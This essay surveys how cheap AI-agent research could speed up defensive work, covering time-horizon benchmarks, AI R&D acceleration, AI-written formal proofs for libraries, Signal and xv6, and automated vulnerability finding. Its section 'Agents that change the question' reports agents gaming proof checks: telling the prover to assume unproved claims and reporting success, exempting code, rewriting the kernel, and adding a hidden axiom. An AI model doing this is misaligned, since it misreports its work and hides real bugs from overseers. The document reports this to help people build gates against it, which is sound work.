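# Defensive research programs that would gain most from cheap automated research

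## What cheap automated research is, and how to tell which programs need it

Automated research is research and engineering that AI agents do mostly by themselves, while people set the goals and check the results. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it write and run programs, read files and search the literature, and it can work on a task for hours.

A lot of defensive work consists of this kind of labor. Engineers prove that a program cannot fail in certain ways, repair flaws in old software, or rewrite it in a safer language. Biologists look for new pathogens in sewage and design vaccines. Other researchers try to work out what happens inside AI models, or harden the computers that run power grids and waterworks. Some of these programs move slowly because few people have the skills. Cheap automated research would help them much more than it would help programs held up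 by clinical trials or by water companies that have nobody to install a fix. It matters which defenses would speed up because attackers can use the same AI, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

### The idea of speeding up defenses on purpose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea differential technological development in the 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology, people may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the harmful ones and speeding up the ones that protect against them. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it exists a year before an engineered virus appears than if it arrives a year after.

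Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. It means building faster while favoring technologies that make defending easier than attacking, whether against armies, germs, hackers or falsehoods. Buterin also made the political argument that when defense is easy, people don't need a powerful central authority to keep them safe. The proposal's weakness is that it can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it, so whether it counts as defensive depends largely on who gets it first and how quickly they act on what it finds.

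Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applied the argument to AI's own uses in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). It sorts the promising applications into three clusters:

- epistemic tools, such as good forecasting, which help people see trouble coming;
- tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation or the checking of treaties;
- tools aimed at one particular risk, such as automated safety research or surveillance for pandemic pathogens.

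It proposes developing such tools sooner. Before the models are good enough, people can prepare the data and surrounding software, clear obstacles to adoption, or persuade those who control computing power to devote more of it to protective research. On this view, even a small gain in time could be decisive if it means a risk-reducing capability arrives before the risky one. A group can also usually speed up a defense on its own, whereas slowing a dangerous technology tends to require everyone's consent.

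Most of the defensive programs above belong to the third cluster, where the beneficiaries are often the general public. The objection that companies will build the profitable tools anyway is therefore weaker for these programs than for forecasting, which has customers. The proposal does not establish which of these programs would respond most to a sudden abundance of research labor. That depends on what the agents can do and on what else each program has to wait for.

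### What AI agents can do in late 2026

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the phrase for a system that people can hand a clearly specified research task, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

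The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

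Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Tenfold increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,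 found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and then get steadily harder, so the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much bigger than the step from 3 minutes to 30.

A larger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They come with full instructions, and most can be scored by a computer. METR also compares the person in the benchmark to a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the benchmark with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models of September. The companies' own records gave figures 133 and 177 times smaller, or about twelve minutes and nine. Some of that gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection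 Naam takes up, and 80% is a stricter standard than 50%. Agents do better at a looser standard, though still far short of 27 hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI data from November in which agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help.

Performance also varies widely around this average. In the same data, agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. They do worst where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a trial described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research institute gave six models, including the two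 strongest public ones, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

"Cheap" also needs a qualification. A single task may cost very little, but a program that runs thousands of agents still needs a budget. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users of coding agents spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing.

### How much faster AI makes AI research

AI companies have automated their own research further than anyone else, so their experience is the best available guide to how faster labor turns into faster progress, but they disagree about this.

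Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models rate how automated each one was. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, adds that Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. The ratings come from the same family of models that did the work, and they measure who does the tasks, not how fast the company advances.

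METR, an outside organization, estimated the speed of Anthropic's progress after spending part of the autumn inside the company with unusual access to its data. It concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders cannot fully retrace the reasoning because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

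Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that AI automates some parts of AI research but does not significantly accelerate it end to end. AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the new model's unusually good scores to more computing power and organizational investment. Then, on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in the quality and pace of recent releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

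Some of the disagreement may come from whether each side counted unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that the case for acceleration rests on including them, and that someone looking only at public models can argue that the pace has hardly changed. The low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, is also close to no significant change. Staff impressions will not settle the disagreement. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged the company's survey of its employees to be little evidence either way, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

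But no estimate of overall progress comes near the increase in activity. Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Overall progress is perhaps twice as fast, and much of the difference must lie in the parts of the work that did not speed up.

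### A formula for the speed-up

Suppose a project takes one unit of time from start to finish. Let *f* be its labor share, the fraction of that time that goes on research labor: skilled thinking, coding, analysis and writing. The remaining 1 − *f* goes on physical experiments, manufacturing, approvals and installation. If automation makes the labor *s* times faster, the labor shrinks to *f*/*s* and the rest stays as it was. The project now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, and so

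speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who reasoned in the same way in 1967 about the limits of parallel computers.

| Labor share *f* | Speed-up if labor is 10 times faster | Speed-up if labor takes no time at all | A ten-year project, with labor 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 5.5 years |
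| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 9.1 years |

For *f* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, the sum is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and 1/0.19 is about 5.3. In the bottom row, labor is a tenth of the project, so even perfect and instantaneous research saves only about a year in ten, and further improvement in AI models adds almost nothing. Finishing that project any sooner would require speeding up the other nine tenths.

AI research provides a rough real example. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models) includes a guess that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. Setting the formula equal to 2 with *s* = 5 gives *f* = 0.625. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take about ten times the uplift it then observed, or labor about forty times faster, which gives an *f* of about 0.51. A modest difference in the labor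 share therefore corresponds to an eightfold difference in how much the AI must speed up labor. Estimates of *f* for other programs are no more precise than this, so small differences between them should not determine which programs are favored.

In AI research, much of what remains is computing time for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a shortage of computing time did not prevent Anthropic's twofold gain. This rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still limit progress later.

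### What the formula leaves out

Only labor that other steps have to wait for should count toward *f*, because steps can run in parallel. If one team spends a year writing a sensor's software while another spends that year building the sensor, writing the software instantly would not finish the project any sooner. Parallel work can also favor the defender. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a thousand agents can do them all at once. Defensive work that can be split this way gains more from cheap labor than the speed of a single agent suggests.

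The formula also assumes a fixed list of projects. When skilled labor is expensive, people never start most of the projects they could do, because the work would cost more than anyone will pay. Cheap labor makes such projects worth doing, such as a careful review of obscure but widely used software. Speed-up is the wrong measure for these projects, because they would otherwise never have started.

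Labor's share of project time, *f*, changes as the work speeds up. If labor starts at 90% and becomes ten times faster, it makes up only 47% of the remaining time, so a second tenfold gain makes the project only 1.7 times faster. The share can also rise if researchers find a way to replace a slow laboratory test with a simulation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described what sits inside the 1 − *f* in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker, and Amodei asks the same about intelligence. Five things limit the return:

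- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- missing data, which no amount of thinking replaces;
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems, which defeats prediction;
- constraints from people, including laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei expects these limits to be tightest at first and then, except for physical laws, to loosen as intelligence is used to get around them, for instance through better experiments. For defenses that have to be ready within a few years, the tight early limits matter most.

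### Two further questions

The labor share does not measure how well agents can do the labor. A good first guide to that is whether a machine can check the result. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields a computer can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which lets developers train models by trial and error at vast scale. Automatic checking also matters once agents are doing the research, because checking by people limits the speed-up. If a third of the labor in the project with a labor share of 0.9 is checking that people must still do at their old pace, the new duration is 0.1 for the other steps, 0.3 for the checking and 0.06 for the accelerated labor. The speed-up drops from 5.3 to about 2.2.

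The other question is who must act before anyone is protected. A finished result protects nobody until somebody uses it, and that wait, the adoption time, is not part of the research project. If the research takes one year and adoption takes two, making the research 5.3 times faster brings protection after about 26 months instead of 36. Adoption time depends on who has to act. The maker of a web browser can send a fix to most of its users within days. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program has to read a proposed change before accepting it, a regulator has to approve a vaccine, and a power company may have to send a technician to every substation.

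## Proving that software is correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement, with a computer checking each step. The work needs no laboratory, factory or regulator, so nearly all the time in a verification project goes to research labor. It also suits AI agents, which do best on tasks where a machine can check the result. Yet for decades the method protected very little software, because few people could write such proofs and large ones took years.

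A proof that a program meets a requirement covers every input the requirement applies to. Testing covers only the inputs that testers try, so an attacker may still find another one that makes the program fail.

### A proof about a very small program

A function can return the larger of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, with the code "if *a* > *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b*."

Somebody first has to write the specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. For every *a* and *b*, the result *r* must satisfy three conditions:

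- *r* ≥ *a*
- *r* ≥ *b*
- *r* = *a* or *r* = *b*

The proof then follows the two branches of the code. If *a* > *b*, the function returns *a*, so *r* = *a*. The first and third conditions hold immediately, and the second holds because *a* > *b*. If *a* is not greater than *b*, the function returns *b*, and the same reasoning works with *a* and *b* swapped. There are no other cases, so the proof is complete.

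Finally, a proof checker confirms that every step of the argument follows by the rules of logic. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two widely used proof checkers. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly made the first branch return *b*. The proof would then have to show that *b* ≥ *a* when *a* > *b*, which is impossible. The checker would reject every attempt, and the step where the attempts fail would show where the bug is.

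Without the third condition, a useless function that always returned the largest number the computer can store would meet the specification, and the checker would accept a proof that it did.

Real programs also have loops, memory and several processors working at once. Proving a loop correct requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Proofs used to take experts so long because they had to find invariants and state what each part of a large program may assume about the others.

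### What proofs used to cost

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost layer of an operating system, kept as small as possible) whose developers published a proof of its correctness in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the project involved 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. At 220 working days a year, that is about half a person-day per line of C. At the same rate, a program of ten million lines, which is smaller than a modern web browser, would take about 23,000 person-years.

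*Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argued that AI would change these economics and that writing proofs suits language models unusually well. If a model makes up a false step, the checker rejects it and the agent tries again, so nobody has to read the proof. Kleppmann also expected demand for proofs to rise, since people would rather have a proof about AI-written code than review the code themselves.

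### Proofs about 123 libraries

Within a year, agents were writing proofs at a scale no team of people had attempted. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project got its specifications with very little work. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test contains a small entry point that passes the input to the library. The researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications that cover every input instead of only those tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the specifications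 require that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that the programmer left in the code).

The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, or 900 times the length of seL4's, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Some were logic errors, and others were vulnerabilities, such as a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, which can let an attacker take control of it.

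Proving that software never crashes is much weaker than proving it correct, since a decompression library could meet this specification and still turn every file into gibberish. Ruling out memory errors for every input is still valuable because they are among the flaws attackers most want. In one case, the researchers went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a very common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard.

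### The Signal proof

In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved a more demanding kind of property in *AlphaProof Code*. They verified key parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, in machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in nearly every phone. The Signal app, Google Messages and WhatsApp all use the protocol to encrypt messages.

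An agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. A team of other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification. The proofs cover the handshake in which two devices agree on a first secret key, and the "ratchet" that keeps changing the keys as messages go back and forth. They establish four properties:

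- handshake secrecy, meaning that an eavesdropper cannot learn the first key;
- authentication, meaning that nobody can pose as one of the two parties;
- forward secrecy, meaning that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages;
- post-compromise security, meaning that after such a theft the conversation becomes secret again once the parties have exchanged fresh keys.

The project took four weeks, according to the *Wired* report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). It produced about 6.5 million lines of proof according to the technical report, but the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure only as "over three million".

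The researchers found no new flaw in the code they examined, but their specification may have been too weak to expose one. To test this, they ran the system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. It correctly identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. The specification is therefore strong enough to rule out at least the mistakes that Signal's developers have made and noticed.

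EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the researchers verified a small test program built around libsignal's one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) adds that the work excluded group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side channels (leaks through timing, for example). The project did not cover WhatsApp's software either.

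The proofs also depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Lean cannot check whether these lines match reality, so people have to read them and decide whether they are right. That is far less to read than the proofs, which are 250 times as long, but it is still three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

### An operating system in 102 days

The closest modern counterpart to seL4 is a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the xv6 kernel with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (Zeldovich is also among the researchers on Anthropic's library project.) Their proof covers the exact bytes the compiler produces, running on a detailed model of the processor, so a compiler bug could not go undetected.

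Under their main theorem, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a short list of error messages. This holds even if eight processor cores interrupt one another in any order and the power fails at any moment. The theorem would be false if the kernel let one program overwrite another's memory or lost track of its files after a crash. It also covers several other commands, and the case where a user runs an unknown program inside a restricted environment.

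| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Proof per line of code | 23 lines | 240 lines |
| Human effort | 20 person-years | 102 days, two authors |
| Human effort per line of code | about 4 hours | about 15 minutes, if both authors worked full time |

By these figures, human effort per line fell about sixteenfold, while the proof became ten times longer relative to the size of the code. The added length matters less once people no longer have to write or read the proof.

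The comparison is rough, though. The seL4 proof establishes that the C code does exactly what its specification requires. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved only safety properties, which limit what a system may do without requiring it to do anything. A kernel that printed nothing would satisfy their theorem, so they ran xv6 to check that it produces output. They also did not prove that each process's data stays hidden from the others. But they worked with machine code and many cores, and xv6 was not designed for verification. The 102 days also include building the mathematical framework from scratch.

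The two authors also designed the framework and the intermediate layers of the proof, and they wrote prompts for the agents totaling about three times the text of their long paper. Both are professors who have spent years on operating systems. Someone without that background could not expect to verify a kernel in 102 days with the same agents.

The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. One group was discovered when a proof about following file paths failed. The kernel did not check whether a directory still existed before creating a file in it, and a program could exploit this to crash the system.

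### Defects that survived a proof

Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification and accepts that AI has brought it into the mainstream, but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". It can mean that a library never crashes, that a messaging protocol doesn't leak secrets, or that a kernel prints only the right words. Software can have any one of these properties and still contain serious bugs.

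The best record of such bugs comes from a German security company. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify a collection of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. The 77,700-line collection includes encryption routines, secure network connections and a chat client. The SPARK prover breaks a verification task into many small claims, for instance that a number never grows too large for its storage. It proved all 49,280 claims, but the collection still contained defects.

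One mistake was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The agent wrote a routine that packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proof still succeeded because it covered only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows. The smallest version also passed its tests, so the mistake showed up only when Philipp's pipeline compared the larger versions with officially published answers.

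The other case involved SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to distant computers. SSH derives its keys by hashing several fields together in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded, as did the opening handshake, which does not depend on that order. But the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation. Nobody had written a specification of the field order, so no proof could have caught the swap.

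Encryption software also has to take the same time whatever the secret key is, because otherwise an attacker can work out the key from the timing. An ordinary proof that the output is correct cannot detect such a leak. Philipp tested timing with separate tools and made the agent pass that test as well.

In the same study, supervising the agent took about six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable FrodoKEM implementation and proof. That is a ratio of 40 to 1, or about 20 to 1 after adding review and the time spent preparing the agent's instructions. Three of the modules together required 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only, since it rests on a single case and on proofs of a fairly weak property. The result is still in the same direction as the xv6 figures, and it comes from ordinary industrial software.

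### Agents that change the question

An agent that cannot prove a claim can sometimes change the claim instead. Early in Philipp's project, the agent could not prove some claims, so it inserted a command telling the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp forbade this, and the agent later began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof.

The xv6 agent behaved similarly when trying to prove a claim about a function that allocates files. In one attempt it rewrote the kernel to remove the difficulty. In another it added a new axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The researchers caught the rewrite because the agent had no permission to change the official code, and the axiom because an automatic report listed everything the theorem depended on. The original claim turned out to be false because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel. If the axiom had gone unnoticed,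 it would have hidden the kind of bug the proof was meant to find.

These tricks are fairly easy to block once people know about them. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified two cryptographic libraries already in use. People write the requirements, and automatic gates reject any change that weakens them, adds to what the proof assumes or breaks another module. The gates stopped the false successes seen in earlier runs, but they catch only the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to check for. People using this approach will therefore need to be more careful as agents become more inventive.

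### What lies beneath a proof

A proof about a program also depends on the software and hardware underneath it. Ten agents working on their own built lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, and proved it correct, as kirancodes discusses in *who watches the watchers*. The proof did not cover Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, and an overflow turned up there.

Even the description of the processor can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of the RISC-V instruction set and found a bug in it. Philipp's proofs concern SPARK source code, so a compiler bug could invalidate them. Working on machine code, as the xv6, Signal and library projects did, removes the need to trust the compiler but makes the proofs much longer.

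The most worrying bugs are those in the proof checker itself. If it accepts a proof of something false, every result that depends on it is in doubt, and agents trying millions of proofs may be more likely than a person to stumble on such a bug. Both Lean and Rocq have had bugs of this kind. The usual remedy is to run the same proof through a second, independently written checker, since the two are unlikely to share a mistake. Researchers are also working on checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean, so their theorem has now been proved in both systems.

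These risks are real but shrinking. Thousands of proofs rely on the same checker or processor model, so a careful review of it benefits all of them. Each new program, however, needs its own specification, and a mistake in that specification affects only that program.

### Why specifications become the scarce part

Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells that kind of expertise and so has an interest in the conclusion, but their examples are concrete.

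Before anyone can prove that software is correct, somebody must decide what "correct" means. For a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time, they must decide whether items have to come out in the order they went in, or whether it is enough that none gets lost. They must also decide whether the proof has to allow for the computer running out of memory halfway through an operation, and which operations count as a single indivisible step. A proof based on the wrong choice can be valid and still fail to protect the people who use the software.

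Language models can draft specifications too, but they do it much less reliably than they write proofs. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark, in which an AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. (The right answer is 45, because 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> is nine times 3<sup>*x*</sup>.) The system declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

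Larger tests show the same weakness. In one study, an agent translated 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements into a form that Lean accepted, but only 60.5% kept their original meaning. In another, models described real software systems in a specification language. The syntax was nearly perfect, but agreement with the actual code was around 46%. When asked to describe etcd, a widely used database, Claude essentially returned the textbook algorithm that etcd is based on. Having a second model review the output helps only partly, since such reviewers missed a quarter of the failures in one of the studies.

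AI-written specifications are still useful for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have a model describe some of the company's code in Lean, which led to 16 bug fixes. A bug is real even if the description that led to it was incomplete. But it is a mistake to treat a proof about the model's description as a proof about the program.

People can control the specifications and leave the rest of the work to agents. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) applies this approach to part of liblzma, another common compression library. Agents may propose a change to a specification, but a person must approve it before the agents build on it. Working this way, the agents completed 22 proofs about the code that unpacks compressed files.

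Software gains most from cheap proofs when somebody has already written down what it should do. An encryption routine or a file format has a published standard. A library with fuzz tests has at least a definition of failure, and an old program can serve as the specification for its replacement, which is useful when rewriting code in safer languages such as Rust. A hospital's records system has none of these. Its requirements are spread across laws, habits and the memories of its staff, so agents can produce a proof about it only after people have agreed on what it should do.

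Some software also lacks the mathematical groundwork for proofs. Proving anything about a bank's COBOL program first requires a precise model of COBOL or of the machine that runs it. Proofs about programs that do many things at once require a way to reason about every possible order of events. The xv6 work provides one for a small kernel, but most of the recent tools are for simpler cases. Building this groundwork is also research, so automation should make it cheaper, and each piece needs to be built only once.

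### From a proved library to a protected user

A proof helps a user only if it covers the code that the user runs. Anthropic acknowledges that its proofs for 123 libraries do not cover the code most people run. The proofs apply to programs built for RISC-V processors with musl, a small library of basic functions. Most people run the same libraries on Intel-compatible or ARM processors with glibc, a larger equivalent. The proofs do not carry over because the same source code produces different machine code there. The bug fixes do carry over, because a corrected line of source code helps everyone who compiles it. For now, these fixes are probably the project's main benefit to the public.

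The gap is narrowing quickly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project that began in mid-September. By the end of October it had produced what Leip believes is the first published proof covering a complete run of a Linux program on Intel-compatible hardware with glibc. The work is difficult because programmers have optimized glibc so heavily. Its function for comparing two pieces of text takes 316 instructions on the processor the team used, compared with 14 in musl on RISC-V. glibc also chooses different versions of such functions for different processors, so the proof assumes one specific model. The proof also covers only programs that do one thing at a time and carry their own copy of glibc, whereas most programs share the system's copy.

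Each new release of a library has new machine code, which the old proof doesn't cover. When a proof took experts years, this made it impractical to verify software under active development. Agents could repair the proof after each change, if the project's maintainers are willing to make that part of their routine. The maintainers would not have to read the proof, but they would have to keep the specification up to date and wait for the proof to be checked, which took hours for Philipp's collection. In the liblzma project, a group of agents works only on making finished proofs faster to check.

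Users must also receive the same code that was proved correct. In 2024 an attacker who had become a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor in release files of xz-utils, the package that contains the liblzma library. A proof about the library's published source code would not have revealed the backdoor, because the build process inserted the malicious code. Proofs about the finished machine code offer better protection, as long as the distributor checks that it ships the exact file the proof covers.

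All this favors small programs that many others depend on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting the verified version adopted. Signal comes close to this ideal. The proof covers existing libsignal code, so Signal's developers did not have to change anything, and they control both the library and the app. But the proof work uncovered no flaws, so it gave users more reason to trust the software without making it safer. The next change to the verified code will also need a new proof.

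## Finding and repairing flaws in existing software

Nobody is going to prove most existing software correct soon, so defenders still have to find its flaws and repair them one at a time. This work is also nearly all research labor, but several groups have to do it in turn. In 2026 AI agents made finding flaws very cheap. People still have to decide whether each flaw matters, accept a repair and get it to users, and at many open-source projects only a few volunteers can do that.

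### One flaw, from report to release

Billions of people use curl every day, mostly without knowing it, because other programs rely on it to transfer data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg leads the project. A suspected flaw used to go through the following steps, as Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025):

1. Somebody privately reports what they think is wrong.
2. A team of seven experienced maintainers assesses the report, which takes hours or days. They dismiss most reports or treat them as ordinary bugs.
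3. If the flaw is a real vulnerability, they rate its severity as low, medium, high or critical and write a first patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.
4. They write a public warning that lists the affected versions, and give the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities.
5. About a week before the next release, they alert the makers of open-source operating systems, who can then prepare their own updates.
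6. They publish the new version and the warning on the same day.

New versions normally come out every eight weeks, so a finished patch for a minor flaw can wait that long for release. The makers of operating systems and devices then have to pass the new version on, and their customers have to install it.

Somebody first has to find the flaw and build a reproducer, a small test that triggers the flaw and shows it is real. Building one used to be among the hardest parts of an outsider's work, but Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that it now takes "a prompt or two".

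### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether software could find and patch flaws without human help. For the final, the organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs totaling 54 million lines of code. Seven teams entered automated systems that had to find the flaws, prove they were real and write patches. The scoring favored fast patches and accurate submissions.

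The seven systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to the agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. A defender who runs only one of the systems should expect to find and patch fewer flaws.

Published success rates differ because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The systems found 54 flaws and patched 43 of those (80%). They therefore found 77% and patched 61% of the original total, or 86% and 68% of the corrected one. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%.

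The teams spent an average of about $152 per competition task, whether or not the task produced a successful patch. DARPA compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison favors the machines, because bounties often pay for flaws that many skilled people have already missed, while the flaws planted for the competition may be easier to find.

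The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C programs, and the teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws. In one case, the maintainers found and patched the same flaw in parallel.

The contest tested only part of the process. The organizers knew where the planted flaws were and could check a patch against them. A maintainer who receives a report has to work out whether the flaw exists, whether it matters and whether the patch would break something else.

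### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried the approach on real software, on a much larger scale, in Project Glasswing. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company did not release it to the public. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic instead announced access for about 50 partners, so that they could repair important software before other developers had equally capable models. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, TechInformed reports.

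Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Its staff judged that the model's false alarm rate was lower than human testers'.

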